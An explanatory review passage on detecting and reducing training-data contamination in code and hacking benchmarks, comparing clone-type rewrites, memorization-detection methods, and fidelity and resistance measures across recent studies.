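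Juliet has been public for years, and the experiment had no control set of unseen code, so the fall could include both lost recall and broken shortcuts. Checking the model's stated reason helps expose shortcuts, because a model that flags code for its general appearance will often name the wrong cause. It is less useful for exposing memorization, because Juliet's comments explain each flaw, and a model that had memorized them could give the right verdict and reason without analyzing the code.

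## Clone types as a scale for leaked code

Evaluators usually describe a rewritten test by what they did to the code, such as renaming or refactoring, which makes experiments hard to compare. The clone-type scale, which runs from changes in layout (type 1) to different code with the same function (type 4), could be a common measure of how closely a test item resembles training data. It would help with contamination only if recall weakened from one type to the next. Signs that a model has seen a piece of code do weaken along the scale, but much of the measured decline is a side effect of rewriting. Models can also reproduce a program's function in code that looks quite different. In hacking tests, a heavily rewritten program can have the same solution as the original.

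### Detection from type to type

*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods for detecting whether a piece of code was in a model's training data. The dataset contained 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half came from the public training sets behind the StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder models, and the rest from code published since January 2024, too late to be in the training data of the eight models tested.

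The simplest method measures how well the model predicts each token of the code, since code seen in training should be easier to predict. The best method, ReCaLL, measures how much the prediction changes when unseen code precedes it. Li and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random function from the training data above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

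They then turned the training functions into clones of types 1 to 3 and left the unseen functions unchanged. The table shows the results for Python with StarCoder2 7B.

| Change to the training functions | Simplest method | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| Type 1: new layout | 0.600 | 0.839 |
| Type 2: names replaced by synonyms | 0.548 | 0.811 |
| Type 3: 10% of lines changed | 0.517 | 0.766 |
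| Type 3: 30% of lines changed | 0.494 | 0.735 |
| Type 3: 50% of lines changed | 0.483 | 0.730 |
| Synonyms, plus 20% of lines changed | 0.466 | 0.699 |

Detection weakened with almost every step away from the original code. The scores below 0.5 mean that the rewritten training functions were less familiar to the model than code it had never seen. A loss of memorization cannot explain this, because it would make the functions only as unfamiliar as new code. The rewriting itself must have made them harder to predict, for instance by introducing odd names and roundabout statements.

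Li and colleagues also applied the same changes to both halves of the data, so that the unseen half served as a control. Scores then fell much less than when only the possibly seen half was changed. With synonyms and changed lines together, ReCaLL's score fell from 0.786 to 0.711, a loss of 0.075 instead of 0.131. The simplest method's score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.55, instead of to 0.466. An evaluator who rewrote only the possibly seen code would have greatly overestimated how much of the model's memory the rewrite had disrupted.

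Even the controlled scores may not measure memory alone, because the unseen functions are also newer. In an updated version of the paper, Li and colleagues replaced these functions with code from the first seven months of 2026. The simplest method's average AUC rose from 0.578 to 0.738, although the models had seen neither the original functions nor their replacements. Newer code uses unfamiliar libraries and names, so it is harder to predict than older code, even when the older code was not in the training data. The simplest method also scored highest on the two CodeLlama models, although no public documentation shows that their training data included the functions labeled as seen.

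The clone types don't form a consistent order of difficulty either. Changing a tenth of the lines weakened the simplest detection method more than replacing names with synonyms did in Python, but slightly less in Java and C++. Replacing names with random eight-character strings weakened detection more than synonyms did, bringing several methods close to guessing, although both kinds of renaming produce type 2 clones. Le and colleagues found similar differences between kinds of renaming when they asked models to predict outputs.

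A model may also be able to undo some of the changes. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B tidy the code into a conventional style before running the detection methods. The model could not restore the exact names, but for code with both synonyms and changed lines, ReCaLL's average across three models rose from 0.508 to 0.636. Some of this gain probably came from the tidying making the two halves of the data more alike, because the researchers had rewritten only one half but tidied both. An agent that tidies a program before analyzing it could likewise undo some of the differences an evaluator had introduced between the test and the training data.

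These experiments stop at type 3, and the models are small and old. They also measure a faint statistical trace, which may be too weak to help a model answer a question about the code.

### Comparing tasks instead of code

One task can have many correct solutions with little text in common. A program can find the largest number in a list by looping through it, by sorting it and taking the last item, or by calling a built-in function. If a model was trained on one of these solutions and the benchmark's reference answer uses another, comparing the two may show no overlap, even though the model was trained on the task.

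For this reason, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, replaced the clone types with three levels of overlap between tasks:

- Functionally identical tasks have the same goal and equivalent inputs and outputs, so a solution to one also solves the other.
- Nearly identical tasks differ only in a detail, such as a constraint or an extra requirement.
- Tasks with shared logic have different goals but rely on the same core method.

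In one nearly identical pair, the benchmark task is to find the largest number in a list, while the training task is to find that number and its position.

Their tool, TRACER, assigns these labels by comparing task descriptions. A language model first puts the descriptions into a standard format. The tool then discards clearly dissimilar pairs, and a language model labels most of the rest. A final step removes trivial tasks, such as simple list operations, because they appear throughout programming materials. It would probably remove the example about the largest number.

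Di and colleagues tested the tool on 540 pairs that they had labeled by hand, drawn from three coding benchmarks and three public sets of training tasks. They labeled 29 pairs functionally identical, 108 nearly identical, 128 shared logic and 275 unrelated. With GPT-5 as its language model, TRACER reached an average F1 of 0.91 across the four labels. For each label,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the pairs given that label that deserve it, and *R* is the share of the pairs deserving the label that receive it. For nearly identical pairs, *P* was 0.82 and *R* was 0.88, which gives 0.85. With three other language models, the average F1 was between 0.72 and 0.81.

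To compare TRACER with earlier tools, Di and colleagues reduced the labels to related and unrelated. TRACER had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for a tool that compares programs. This supports their case against relying on the code, but the choice of labels also favors TRACER, because almost half of the related pairs share only their logic and a tool built to find copies will miss many of those.

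An F1 of 0.91 means the labels mostly agree with human judgment. It doesn't show that they track memorization, because Di and colleagues did not test whether training on a nearly identical task raises a model's score on a benchmark task more than training on one with shared logic. The lowest level is also hard to separate from ordinary learning, since a programmer who applies a known method to a new problem is using a skill. TRACER also needs access to the training data, which the developers of most frontier models keep private.

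### Recall with little text in common

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for training code that models reproduce in a different form. They gave a model the first line of a function from its training data, along with any code that came before it, and had the model write the rest. They counted the function as functionally memorized if the result met three conditions:

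1. It behaved like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
2. Its text differed substantially from the original, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.
3. A similar model that had not had the same exposure to the function did not produce matching behavior from the same prompt.

The third condition separates memory from general skill. For OLMo-3, an open model, the researchers compared the model with an earlier version saved before it trained on the data in question. They also tested only functions with distinctive logic, such as specific business rules, that a model would be unlikely to invent independently.

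To compare behavior, they had an AI coding agent write about ten inputs for each function, run the original and both models' versions on them, and record what each returned or changed. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3 32B wrote a function with a different structure that matched the original's behavior on 80% of the inputs, while the comparison model's version matched on none. The BLEU score was only 0.26, so a check for copied text would have missed the similarity.

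Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The rates ranged from 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3 32B and were lower for its 7B version. Similar text was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing the code's behavior. For OLMo-3 32B, the text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavior test flagged. Of the functions that the text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave enough like the original to count.

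Meeus and colleagues did not sort these cases by clone type. Some may be renamed copies, since new names alone can push a BLEU score below 0.75, while others are closer to type 4. The comparison models are also imperfect, since the later version of OLMo-3 had trained on more than the functions in the test and may have produced some matches because it was better at programming. And the percentages can't be applied to hacking tests, where the model is given a whole program instead of the start of one function and has many more cues that could trigger recall.

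A model may learn a piece of logic apart from any particular text by seeing it in many forms during training. In Python, the functions that OLMo-3 32B reproduced with different text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data that were similar in meaning but not in wording, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The researchers found only an association, however. Well-known vulnerabilities probably also appear in many forms, since they turn up in many copied and edited libraries.

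Checking behavior is slow, at two to five minutes per function. The best substitute was asking a language model to judge whether two functions are equivalent. The best judge found 68% of the behavioral matches while wrongly flagging 1% of the other functions. At the same false-alarm rate, text comparisons found 26% to 29% of the matches.

### Shared text in recent frontier models

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on stronger models, using a benchmark of 186 tasks based on public software projects. In each task, an agent receives a written specification and an empty folder, and must write the whole project without internet access. It succeeds only if the result passes every hidden test.

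Because the models may have trained on the original projects, Ding and colleagues measured how much of the generated code matched them. They split each file into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and computed

containment = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|

where *G* is the collection of sequences in the generated code and *R* is the collection in the original project. If the generated code has 1,000 sequences and 600 of them also occur in the original, containment is 60%. The table shows the results for six of the 13 models.

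| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |

Frontier models can evidently write out long stretches of public projects from memory, but this did not reliably help them. Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on tasks with containment above 50% than on the other tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. With only 24 to 30 such tasks per model, chance could produce differences of this size. The remembered projects may also have been harder or easier than the rest, and Ding and colleagues had no comparable unseen projects to check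 against.

The formula helps explain how a model can copy so much and still fail. It divides by the amount of generated code, so a model that copied one seventh of a project and wrote nothing else would score 100%. The models generally wrote much less code than the originals contained. Since one failed test fails the whole task, an accurate copy of part of a project may still fail.

Low containment is weak evidence that a model did not use its memory. Replacing a single token can break up to 12 matching sequences, so renaming a few common variables would remove most of the measured overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol may have solved its tasks without recalling the projects, or it may have remembered their designs and implemented them with different code. *ReproBAIT* (2026), an evaluation of whether coding agents can build biological AI tools, counts exact matches of at least 25 tokens and acknowledges the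 same limitation. It therefore also uses a language model to search the agents' transcripts for accurate, non-obvious details of the original tools.

Gurioli and colleagues measured how much renaming weakens exact matching. They replaced some of the names in code fragments, then ran the fragments through OLMoTrace, which traces a model's output to its training data by finding word-for-word matches. With 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 44.3% on a measure that reaches 100% when the true source always ranks first. Their own tool, which combines a search by meaning with a looser text comparison, scored 89.6%. They caution that finding a similar source does not establish that a model memorized it.

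### Distance from the solution

No published cyber evaluation appears to grade its rewritten versions by clone type, though some use variants that would fit the scale. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025) tests whether models can write exploits for five teaching exercises on software security. It prepares a second version of each exercise with names such as `var1` and `function1` to limit recall of published solutions. The renamed programs are in effect type 2 clones.

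Clone type would explain little of the variation in the Evolve-CTF results. Agents did about equally well on versions with added comments (type 1) and renamed versions (type 2). The other insertions all produce type 3 clones, but the solve rate on these ranged from 95.1% with conditionals to 64.0% with all four kinds of insertion.

The scale also measures only how far a version's text has moved from the training data, which doesn't show whether an agent remembers the solution. Honarvar and colleagues kept the exploit strategy and the flag the same in every version of a challenge, so an agent that remembers either one keeps its advantage on a type 3 version if it still recognizes the challenge.

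The known crash input likewise still worked on every version of the refactored C and C++ projects, but scores fell as Zhu and colleagues moved the text further from the original. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate averaged 34.4% with one of three refactorings, 26.7% with two, and 20.0% with all three, so the model was clearly not just submitting a remembered input. Scores could have fallen because the model recognized the code less often or because the code was harder. The clone type would not distinguish these explanations, since refactoring usually produces type 3 whether it is applied once or three times.

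Agents often draw on a more general kind of memory, which no change to the text can remove. *ExploitBench* (2026), which introduced the V8 benchmark, reports that agents used familiar bug patterns and attack methods, much as a human researcher would. In the most reliable runs, they read the patch, worked out which part of the engine it affected and built the attack from there, instead of reproducing a published exploit word for word. The paper does not claim to have ruled out memorization in every run, but it argues that the scoring gives no credit for it. However, Astra later executed code on one task by exploiting a different flaw that it remembered.

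As the pairs of flawed and patched functions showed, the answer can also change while the text stays almost the same. *VulCoCo* (2025) presents a tool for finding copies of known vulnerable code. The tool includes a check by a language model because fixed or partly fixed functions may still resemble the flawed original. If an evaluator graded test items by textual similarity, the patched function would count as a near copy of the flawed one, and a heavily refactored program would count as distant even though it has the same flaw.

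Levels like those in TRACER would fit hacking tests better because they compare what a solver has to do. A test could use the same flaw and program as the training data, the same flaw in a different version of the program, or a new flaw that a known technique can exploit. A remembered crash input might work unchanged in the first case, need adjustment in the second and be useless in the third. Whether success would fall in that order is untested. Evaluators would also have to decide whether the third case counts as contamination. Applying known techniques to new flaws is much of what a skilled attacker does, so a score that discounted it would understate the danger.

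## Testing the remedy on models known to be contaminated

In most experiments so far, researchers could not establish which test items a model had seen. A few got around this by drawing items from a model's published training data, or by training a model on the test themselves. In the largest of these experiments, which used text benchmarks, no way of rewording the questions reliably reduced the benefit of having seen them, and heavier rewording changed what the questions measured. In a smaller experiment on code, however, one combination of changes removed almost all of the advantage a small model had gained by training on the test. None of these experiments used hacking tasks.

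### Code from a published training set

Rao and colleagues took 100 source files, 20 in each of five programming languages, from the public training set of StarCoder. They removed one, three or five lines from each file and asked StarCoder to fill the gap in both the original code and a version rewritten by CODEMORPH. Human assessors judged whether each completion did the same thing as the missing lines. In the pilot, accuracy was 94.3% after single changes. In the main experiment, CODEMORPH changed each file repeatedly, and accuracy fell by an average of 24.67 percentage points.

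CODEMORPH selects its changes with a search that discards any that make the code more similar to the original. Rao and colleagues also tried selecting changes at random for Python and Go.

| Lines to fill in | Python: original | Python: random changes | Python: selected changes | Go: original | Go: random changes | Go: selected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 35% | 65% | 60% | 35% |
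| 3 | 45% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 15% | 35% | 25% | 5% |

Each percentage is based on 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five points. On average, random changes lowered accuracy by 11.7 points and selected changes by 26.7. Rao and colleagues conclude that making code less similar to the original reduces the effect of leaked data. But the added junk code could also explain part of the drop in accuracy.

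Rao and colleagues did not apply the same changes to unseen code, so we can't tell how much of the 24.67-point fall came from lost recall. Code published after StarCoder's training would have served as a control. At about $0.20 per change, rewriting another 100 files would have cost a few hundred dollars, and someone would have had to check them by hand.

StarCoder may not have memorized much that the transformations could disrupt. A model that could recite a file would fill a five-line gap almost as easily as a one-line gap. On the original Python files, StarCoder's accuracy was 80% for one line but only 25% for five, which looks more like prediction from context than recall. A file's presence in the training set doesn't show that the model memorized it.

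Some rewrites also made the task easier. When CODEMORPH moved a complicated condition into its own function, StarCoder only had to write a call to that function instead of the whole condition. The average fall includes these gains as well as the losses, so it does not cleanly measure added difficulty either.

### Fidelity and resistance

An experimenter who deliberately contaminates a model can keep a clean copy for comparison. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* and compared the two copies question by question.

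Let *M* be the clean model and *M*<sup>*D*</sup> the same model after training on the benchmark *D*. Let *D*<sup>*S*</sup> be the benchmark after rewriting by strategy *S*. *R* is a model's list of results on a test, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and *H* is the share of questions on which two such lists differ. Then

fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D*<sup>*S*</sup>))

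resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*<sup>*S*</sup>), *R*(*M*<sup>*D*</sup>, *D*<sup>*S*</sup>))

Fidelity is high if the clean model gets the same questions right before and after the rewrite. Resistance is high if training on the original questions doesn't change the results on the rewritten ones.

The table gives invented results for a test with ten questions.

| Model | Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
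|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Clean | Rewritten | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Contaminated | Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Contaminated | Rewritten | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The clean model's results differ between the two tests on questions 3, 4, 5 and 6, so fidelity is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. On the rewritten test, the two copies' results differ on questions 7 and 8, so resistance is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Without rewriting, fidelity would be 1, and resistance would be 0.6 because the copies' results differ on four of the original questions.

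In this example, the rewrite makes the test harder, lowering the clean model's score by 20 points, but the recall that survives adds 20 points to the contaminated model's score. The contaminated model therefore scores 50% on the rewritten test, the same as the clean model on the original. An evaluator who compared only those averages would wrongly conclude that the rewrite had worked perfectly. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) raises the same objection to research on suppressing memorized answers while a model generates text, because that research has usually relied on the gap between average scores.

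In a dangerous-capability evaluation, low resistance usually leaves the score inflated, while low fidelity means the rewritten test measures something else, so the score may be too low or too high.

Neither measure shows whether a change was for better or worse, so evaluators still need the scores. Resistance also falls when the extra training makes a model worse. After mild contamination with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, one seven-billion-parameter model failed 22.3% of the problems it had previously solved. Those failures lower resistance even though they do not inflate the score.

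Fidelity is harder to measure in hacking tests because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the Chicago refactoring experiment, two of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at identical code could have different outcomes about 46% of the time by chance alone. At that rate, even an unchanged test would appear to have a fidelity of only 0.54. Sun and colleagues suggest replacing *H* with a correlation when scores are not simply right or wrong. Evaluators could use this correlation for success rates over repeated attempts.

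### Sixteen ways to reword a text benchmark

Sun and colleagues used five text benchmarks: grade-school science (ARC-Challenge), grade-school math (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and questions about invented people and places (RepliQA). They ran three contamination checks on 14 open models and kept the ten that passed all three. Those ten models had between 3 and 34 billion parameters.

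Each model was contaminated in two ways. Mild contamination meant training once on three copies of the benchmark mixed with 20,000 unrelated examples. Intensive contamination meant training three times on the benchmark alone. Scores rose in every case, though by very different amounts. Intensive contamination raised Yi-1.5-34B's score on RepliQA by 92.9 points, but Qwen2.5-32B's score on ARC-Challenge by only 2.2 points.

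The researchers then tested 16 strategies meant to preserve each question's meaning. Some made one kind of change, such as adding typos, replacing words with synonyms or translating the question. Others combined several changes. For example, ITD adds relevant context, rearranges sentences, substitutes synonyms and rewords the answer choices. MPA does all of this and also adds wrong choices and shuffles their order. The table shows averages for the ten models after mild contamination.

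| Change | MMLU: fidelity | MMLU: resistance | TruthfulQA: fidelity | TruthfulQA: resistance | RepliQA: fidelity | RepliQA: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.794 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.794 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Chinese translation | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.791 | 0.829 | 0.963 | 0.801 |
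| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.716 | 0.834 | 0.957 | 0.871 |

No strategy was significantly more resistant than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. The heavier combinations were significantly more resistant on some, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA, but they generally lost more fidelity. On the original MMLU questions, mild contamination changed about 12% of the results. MPA reduced this to about 10%, but also changed the clean models' results on 31% of the questions.

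Chinese translation probably blocked recall on RepliQA, where both measures were above 0.96, but the fidelity figure means little. The model's score rose by 92.9 points, so it must have started at 7.1% or lower, and a clean model that fails nearly every question will fail nearly every translated question too. A hacking benchmark that is too hard for the clean model would have the same problem. If a faulty rewrite made every challenge unsolvable, resistance would be 1, because the clean and contaminated copies would both fail everything.

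A rewrite can change what a test measures. For example, MPA added "in the United States" to a TruthfulQA question about the age at which people can vote, which made the original answer wrong. Fidelity can flag a rewriting strategy that does this for review, but someone still has to read the questions to find out what went wrong.

On two benchmarks, Sun and colleagues also tested four strategies that replace a question with a new one on a related subject. After mild contamination, resistance rose to between 0.91 and 0.98, significantly above the unchanged test, but fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. A language model wrote the new questions and their answers, and a human expert found that at least one answer was wrong.

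These results are a reason for caution in cyber evaluations, but they don't show how a particular code transformation would perform. Replacing words with synonyms barely changed resistance on MMLU or TruthfulQA, and it is somewhat like renaming identifiers, since both leave the structure the same. But a multiple-choice question has a short answer that a model can memorize whole, while a hacking task may take dozens of steps. Evaluators can also check more strictly that a transformation has preserved the meaning of code, because they can run both versions.

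### A code model trained on its test

In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder by training it on the code benchmark CRUXEval for 20 passes, which roughly tripled its score on the original questions. They then compared the model before and after this training on three rewritten versions of CRUXEval, each combining three kinds of change.

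One version converted loops from one form to another, replaced fixed numbers with small calculations, and gave variables random names. Training on the test had an "almost negligible" effect on this version, though more of the advantage remained on the others. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that rewriting code can prevent recall, because the two models differ only in whether they trained on the test.

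This result is still limited. Twenty training passes could have taught a small model to recite exact text, and even modest changes to the code would disrupt that kind of recall, whereas a larger model may remember what a program does. Such heavy training may also have damaged the model's general ability, which could have lowered its score enough to hide any recall that survived the changes. Sun and colleagues checked for this damage by measuring how well their models predicted unrelated text, but Guan and colleagues report no such check. Guan and colleagues also compare average scores, which can match even when the results on individual questions differ.

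The same rewrite lowered the scores of ten other models on CRUXEval by between 13 and 28 points. Guan and colleagues did not know whether those models had seen the benchmark, so they could not tell whether scores fell because the models could no longer recall answers or because the rewritten programs were harder. They also scored each type of rewrite only on the programs it could alter, and only 306 of the 800 CRUXEval programs contain the kind of loop that this one converts. If those programs were already harder than the rest, scores would have fallen even without any effect from the rewrite. Renaming alone, which applied to 785 of the 800 programs, lowered the scores of seven of the ten models by no more than 2.8 points.

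Another option is to rewrite the problem description. In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) changed the story around a programming problem but kept its solution. For example, a request to split a string into words became a task for the developer of a recommendation system. They report that the rewritten problems still reflected models' reasoning ability after the models had been contaminated with the originals. In most hacking tests, however, the agent also receives the program, which would stay recognizable if only the description changed.

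### When exposure raises code scores

A model's exposure to a test does not always raise its score. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, studied three tasks: translating code, writing it from a description and summarizing it. They distinguished four kinds of exposure:

- input only, such as the Java function that the model has to translate into C#
- output only, such as the C# translation
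- both, but in separate places
- both, side by side as a pair

The researchers trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch with and without the test items, so they had copies known to be clean. After extensive further training on the tasks, no kind of exposure to the test items raised scores significantly. Without that further training, GPT-2's Java-to-C# translations scored 34.8 on a measure of overlap with the reference code when it had been trained on the paired Java and C# code, compared with 21.0 when it had not. The advantage was still visible after a small amount of further training and faded as training continued.

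LLaMA 33B and StarCoder were too large to retrain, so Yang and colleagues took 100 items for each task from the models' public training data. Scores were significantly higher than on the comparison set only for pairs, with relative increases of 5.6% to 21.8% for writing code and 6.5% to 18.4% for summaries. For example, StarCoder scored 27.9 for writing Java on the exposed items and 25.4 on the comparison set.

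The comparison set was the same items with some identifiers renamed and the descriptions adjusted to match. Yang and colleagues therefore assumed that renaming removes the benefit of exposure, the assumption an evaluator would want to test. They searched the training data for the renamed items and found no copies, but a model may still recognize an item whose exact text is new. The true benefit of exposure was larger than reported if the models recalled some of the renamed items, and smaller if the new names made the items harder.

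Renaming did not significantly lower scores for the other kinds of exposure, so the new names alone probably did not make the tasks much harder. This comes close to an unseen control, but the items were different. When the models had seen only the code, the researchers wrote descriptions that averaged 87 to 217 tokens, while the descriptions that came with the code in the training data averaged 29 to 51. A model with fuller instructions may depend less on familiar names.

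Renaming may even have raised scores in some cases. LLaMA's Python-to-Java translations scored 26.5 on the renamed items and 24.8 on the exposed ones, with almost no variation between runs. The published *p*-value is 1.000, which only a one-sided test could produce for such a consistent difference. The test was for higher scores on exposed items, so it could not detect a gain from renaming.

For hacking benchmarks, the findings suggest that a write-up quoting a challenge's code beside its solution would help a model more than a vulnerable program and an advisory published separately. Yang and colleagues say researchers need not keep building new benchmarks for tasks whose inputs and outputs appear only separately in training data. Following that advice would be risky for dangerous-capability evaluations, because the experiments used small functions and models from 2023 or earlier, and they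 measured overlap with a reference text. A current model may be able to connect an advisory to the program it describes.

### Choosing unseen items

Evaluators of leading models usually have neither the training data nor a copy of the model trained without the benchmark. They can still apply the same transformations to tasks the model has not seen, a control that Evolve-CTF lacked, and compare the drop in score on those tasks with the drop on the benchmark. However, it is hard to decide which tasks count as unseen.

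In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data, on half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. They trained it on either exact copies or reworded equivalents of the items, together with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

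| Benchmark | Training items | Gain on the seen half | Gain on the unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning problems) | Exact or reworded | About 20 | About 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | Exact | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | Reworded | 2 | 7 |

The model's scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, so it had learned something specific to each test. Training on text that only resembled the MuSR items barely changed its MuSR score.

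An evaluator who used the unseen half as a clean baseline would estimate that training on exact copies raised the MBPP score by 8 points instead of 17. On MuSR, the evaluator would see no gain from contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) therefore calls a model clean only if it has trained on neither the test items nor other items from the same distribution, such as another random part of the same benchmark.

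The same problem could affect a control for rewritten hacking challenges. New challenges from the same organizers may follow templates the model has already learned. If a rewrite disrupts that knowledge, scores will fall on both old and new challenges, and subtracting one fall from the other will hide the effect. Challenges from a different source would avoid this, but they would be harder to match for difficulty, as the comparison of reused and live competitions showed. Testing both kinds of control would help separate memory of particular challenges from familiarity with a style.

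Deliberate contamination usually involves much heavier exposure than a model would get by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic amount. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training items were equivalent to a benchmark item, and added reworded MuSR items at that rate. Scores on the unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models.
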